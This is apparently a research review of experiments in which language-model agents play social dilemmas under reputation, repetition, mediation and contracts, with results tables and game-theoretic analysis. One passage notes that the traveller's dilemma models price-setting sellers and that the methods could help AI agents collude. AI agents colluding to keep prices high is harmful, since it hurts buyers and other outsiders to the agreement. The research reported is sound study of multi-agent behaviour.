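The researchers prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a game's Nash equilibrium, all four mechanisms can support that outcome in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the game must also be likely enough to continue. The equilibrium is subgame perfect except under simple reputation, for which they prove only a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfect means that nobody gains by deviating even after someone else has deviated, so the players' threats are credible. The proof for fuller reputation relies on players being able to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which they can't do from the simple record.

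Under repetition and reputation, players cooperate until someone defects and then punish the defector. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each of at least the next three rounds, if they take place. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the expected loss is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

Mediators and contracts change the current round instead. Suppose a mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, and suppose a contract makes each player pay 2 points to a partner who cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent then earns:

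| Agent's choice | Partner delegates or cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator: delegate | 2 | 1 |
| Mediator: defect | 1 | 1 |
| Contract: cooperate | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Contract: defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. Under the contract, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting whatever the partner does. The payments cancel when both cooperate, so an outside party that can enforce the contract could get cooperation without spending anything. A mediator that only gave advice would achieve nothing here, because defecting would still earn more.

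The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. If no other agent signs a contract or delegates to a mediator, an agent gains nothing by doing so.

### How much the agents cooperated

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
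|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, almost every agent defected almost all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games.

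The trust results make reputation look better than it was. The two players' points total 20 if the investor invests and 8 if not, whatever the partner does, so a score of 0.67 means that investors invested about two thirds of the time. It doesn't show whether their partners shared anything. Without the trust game, simple reputation averages only 0.21.

Contracts raised the total payoff, but the agents shared it unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

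Agents that couldn't design a good rule could still benefit from one proposed by another agent. In most settings, at least one proposal was approved by every agent 70 to 90 percent of the time. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why mediation did worse than contracts.

The mechanisms ranked differently in a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check. Agents averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with simple reputation, 4.33 with contracts, and 3.67 without a mechanism. In that game, players mainly need a reason to expect each other to cooperate.

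Outsiders may not always want these mechanisms to succeed. The researchers present the traveller's dilemma as a game in which two sellers set prices, so "cooperation" means keeping prices high. They warn that their methods could help agents collude.

### Selection among models

The researchers also simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. They started with equal shares of all six agents and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation and contracts.

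Selection changed the mix of models but not how any of them played, so the result means that the highest-earning agents also cooperated with each other. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner but ended as the second-worst after the mix of models changed.

They could not run this test for reputation. The calculation requires each model's earnings against each possible set of co-players, but under reputation an agent's earnings depend on a changing series of partners and their records. It is therefore unclear whether competition between models would make reputation, the least effective mechanism, more or less effective.

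### Why reputation did so little

The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Agents most often cited maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, including when they cooperated. Under reputation, 58 percent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players, much more than under the other mechanisms. Agents sometimes cited reciprocity under repetition, but not under reputation.

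Their actions fit this. They punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If they did so because the partner had a record at all, an agent would have gained by changing its name even after cooperating. The difference could also have arisen because players lack a history only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined after that.

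Such a decline could also explain why agents in the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation cooperated less as the continuation probability rose, although a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. They cooperated about 54 percent of the time when the probability was 0.7, 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9. The researchers played a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance that the game would get that far, so the first round counts for roughly 30 percent of the result at 0.7 but only about 10 percent at 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then falls, the measured rate drops as the continuation probability rises, even if the agents behave identically.

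The evidence that fuller histories do harm is also weak. Simple reputation did better than fuller histories in all four games, but when the settings of the prisoner's dilemma varied, it did better in three of five cases and worse in two.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. No pair met twice, and each agent decided four times whether to help. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages. The prompts described the agents as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.99.

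The table shows how often agents helped. The first four models are ordinary chat models, and Zhu and colleagues class the other four as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
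| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The reasoning models helped almost exclusively when there was gossip and no known last round, the one setting where cooperation can be an equilibrium. If the last round is known, a donor has no reason to help in it, and the same then holds for every earlier round. Without gossip, later partners can't find out what a donor did. GPT-4o Mini kept helping even when doing so could not increase its payoff.

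Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. Their equilibrium depends on recipients reporting honestly. This honesty is fragile because recipients gain nothing from either telling the truth or lying, since their own treatment depends only on what others report about them.

The strategy in their proof also shares Image Scoring's fault of punishing donors who refuse to help known defectors. Excusing these refusals, as Simple Standing does, fixes the proof.

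Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced worded messages with a 1 or a 0 and left the agents to work out what these meant. Several models did worse than with full messages even when the prompt explained the signal. Part of the reason may be that a single good-or-bad signal can't explain why a donor refused, as a worded message can.

Gossip also held up fairly well against abuse. When one agent always defected, the others helped it less and less as the criticism accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two.

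### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least six ways:

| | *CoopEval*, prisoner's dilemma | Zhu and colleagues, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit relative to cost | 2 | 5 |
| Weight of the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Record | Last three rounds | Every message so far |
| Who judges | Each agent for itself | The recipient, in public |
| Population | A mixture of models | Copies of one model |
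| Instructions | Maximise total points | Also be rational and far-sighted |

The first two may matter most. If partners respond only to an agent's last action, cooperating is worthwhile when it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least the cost divided by the discounted benefit. This threshold is 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5 percentage points, in the first experiment and 1/(0.99 × 5), or about 20 points, in the second. Agents that respond to records in the same way could therefore do better by defecting in the first experiment and cooperating in the second.

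Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which both players act at once, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With gossip, cooperation in this version averaged about 65 percent across the eight models, with a range of 17 to 100 percent, compared with an average of 86 percent in the donation game. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the choice of game. The weight of the next round probably matters too, because cooperation generally rose, especially among the reasoning models, when Zhu and colleagues raised only the discount factor. The length of the record is a less likely explanation, at least over a few rounds. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, agents with simple reputation cooperated about 49 percent of the time when they saw two past rounds, 41 percent with three and 42 percent with four. Neither experiment shows how much each of the other differences contributes.

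### Sensitivity to reputation

There is some evidence that a model's instructions affect how it responds to a partner's strategy. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students. On average, the three reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, close to the students' gap of 33.5 points. The two models without reasoning cooperated almost equally with both. The reasoning models often calculated the best move for a single round. When the prompt reminded one of them, Qwen3-8B, that this move might not give the highest total, the gap in its cooperation rose from 53 to 80 points.

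Jung and colleagues then tested reputation in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent saw a stranger's score, from −5 to 5, and a short record consistent with that score. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent either that its choice would be public and affect its own score, or that its choice would stay anonymous.

| Percentage-point increase in cooperation | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning |
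|---|---|---|
| With partners who have high scores instead of low ones | 53 | 37 |
| When the agent's own choice is public | 12 | 4 |

Both groups responded much more strongly to their partner's reputation than to their own. A reputation system needs both responses, because discriminating against bad players deters defection only if players act to avoid a bad rating. But each trial ended after one round, so a better score could not earn the agent anything. The models may have responded weakly to their own reputation only because it had no later use, and the test doesn't show how they would act if it did.

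### Language models as judges

An outside party could also use a language model to assign the reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, first worked out which actions a judge should approve of in a three-player public goods game. Each contribution costs 1, and the players share R times the total equally. Cooperation is most stable under norms that follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", which means that good players contribute if both co-players are good and don't contribute if exactly one is bad.

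A single bad player in a group should be enough to make good players withhold their contributions. In a population of mostly good players, a defector nearly always meets two good ones, so how they treat a single bad player decides whether defecting raises a player's total payoff. Defecting saves a player 1 − R/3, since contributing 1 would have returned R/3 to it. If both co-players withhold their contributions in the next game, the defector loses 2R/3. Without errors, this loss exceeds the saving whenever R is above 1, which is true of any game where cooperation is worthwhile. If only one co-player withheld, R would have to exceed 1.5.

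The judge must therefore approve when a good player refuses to contribute to a group with one bad member. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every combination of action and reputations 50 times. Given only a description of the game, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whatever the co-players' reputations, which is close to Image Scoring.

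Adding background to the prompt helped only partly. One prompt summarised the leading eight norms, and another said the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders. With either prompt, the models approved of refusals more often when both co-players were bad, but still only in a minority of cases when one was. Wei and colleagues call the models overly forgiving, although they forgive only defectors. A player who punishes a defector as the rule requires would usually lose its good reputation.

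None of the prompts stated the rule, so the test shows how these models judge by default, not whether they can apply a norm that a platform gives them. A platform that has chosen a norm should write it out in full, including when a refusal deserves approval. It should also let bad players recover, because 12 of the 128 norms that follow the rule in three-player games can trap a population in a state where almost everyone is bad, particularly when judges wrongly condemn players much more often than they wrongly approve of them.

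### Agents that adapt without training

The main limitation of these experiments is that no model's weights change. An agent adapts only to what it reads during the game, such as a partner's record, the gossip or its own notes. The population in *CoopEval* adapts only because some models replace others. Elizaveta Tennant and co-workers have fine-tuned language models towards moral choices, but that changes the agents' preferences instead of the game they play. *CoopEval* leaves fine-tuned agents to future work. The four studies also use only models from 2024 or 2025.

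The payoffs suggest how training under each mechanism might go. Under the example contract, cooperating always earns 1 point more than defecting, so a policy-gradient or no-regret learner has a clear reason to cooperate from the start. Delegating to the mediator earns more only when the partner also delegates. If the partner delegates 10 percent of the time and otherwise defects, the advantage is just 0.1 points on average, and learning could be slow or stall.

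When agents play repeatedly or have reputations, the reward for cooperating comes in later rounds. A training method that credits each action only with the current round's points would therefore teach them to defect. The same would happen if a mediator paid the agents based on their past record.
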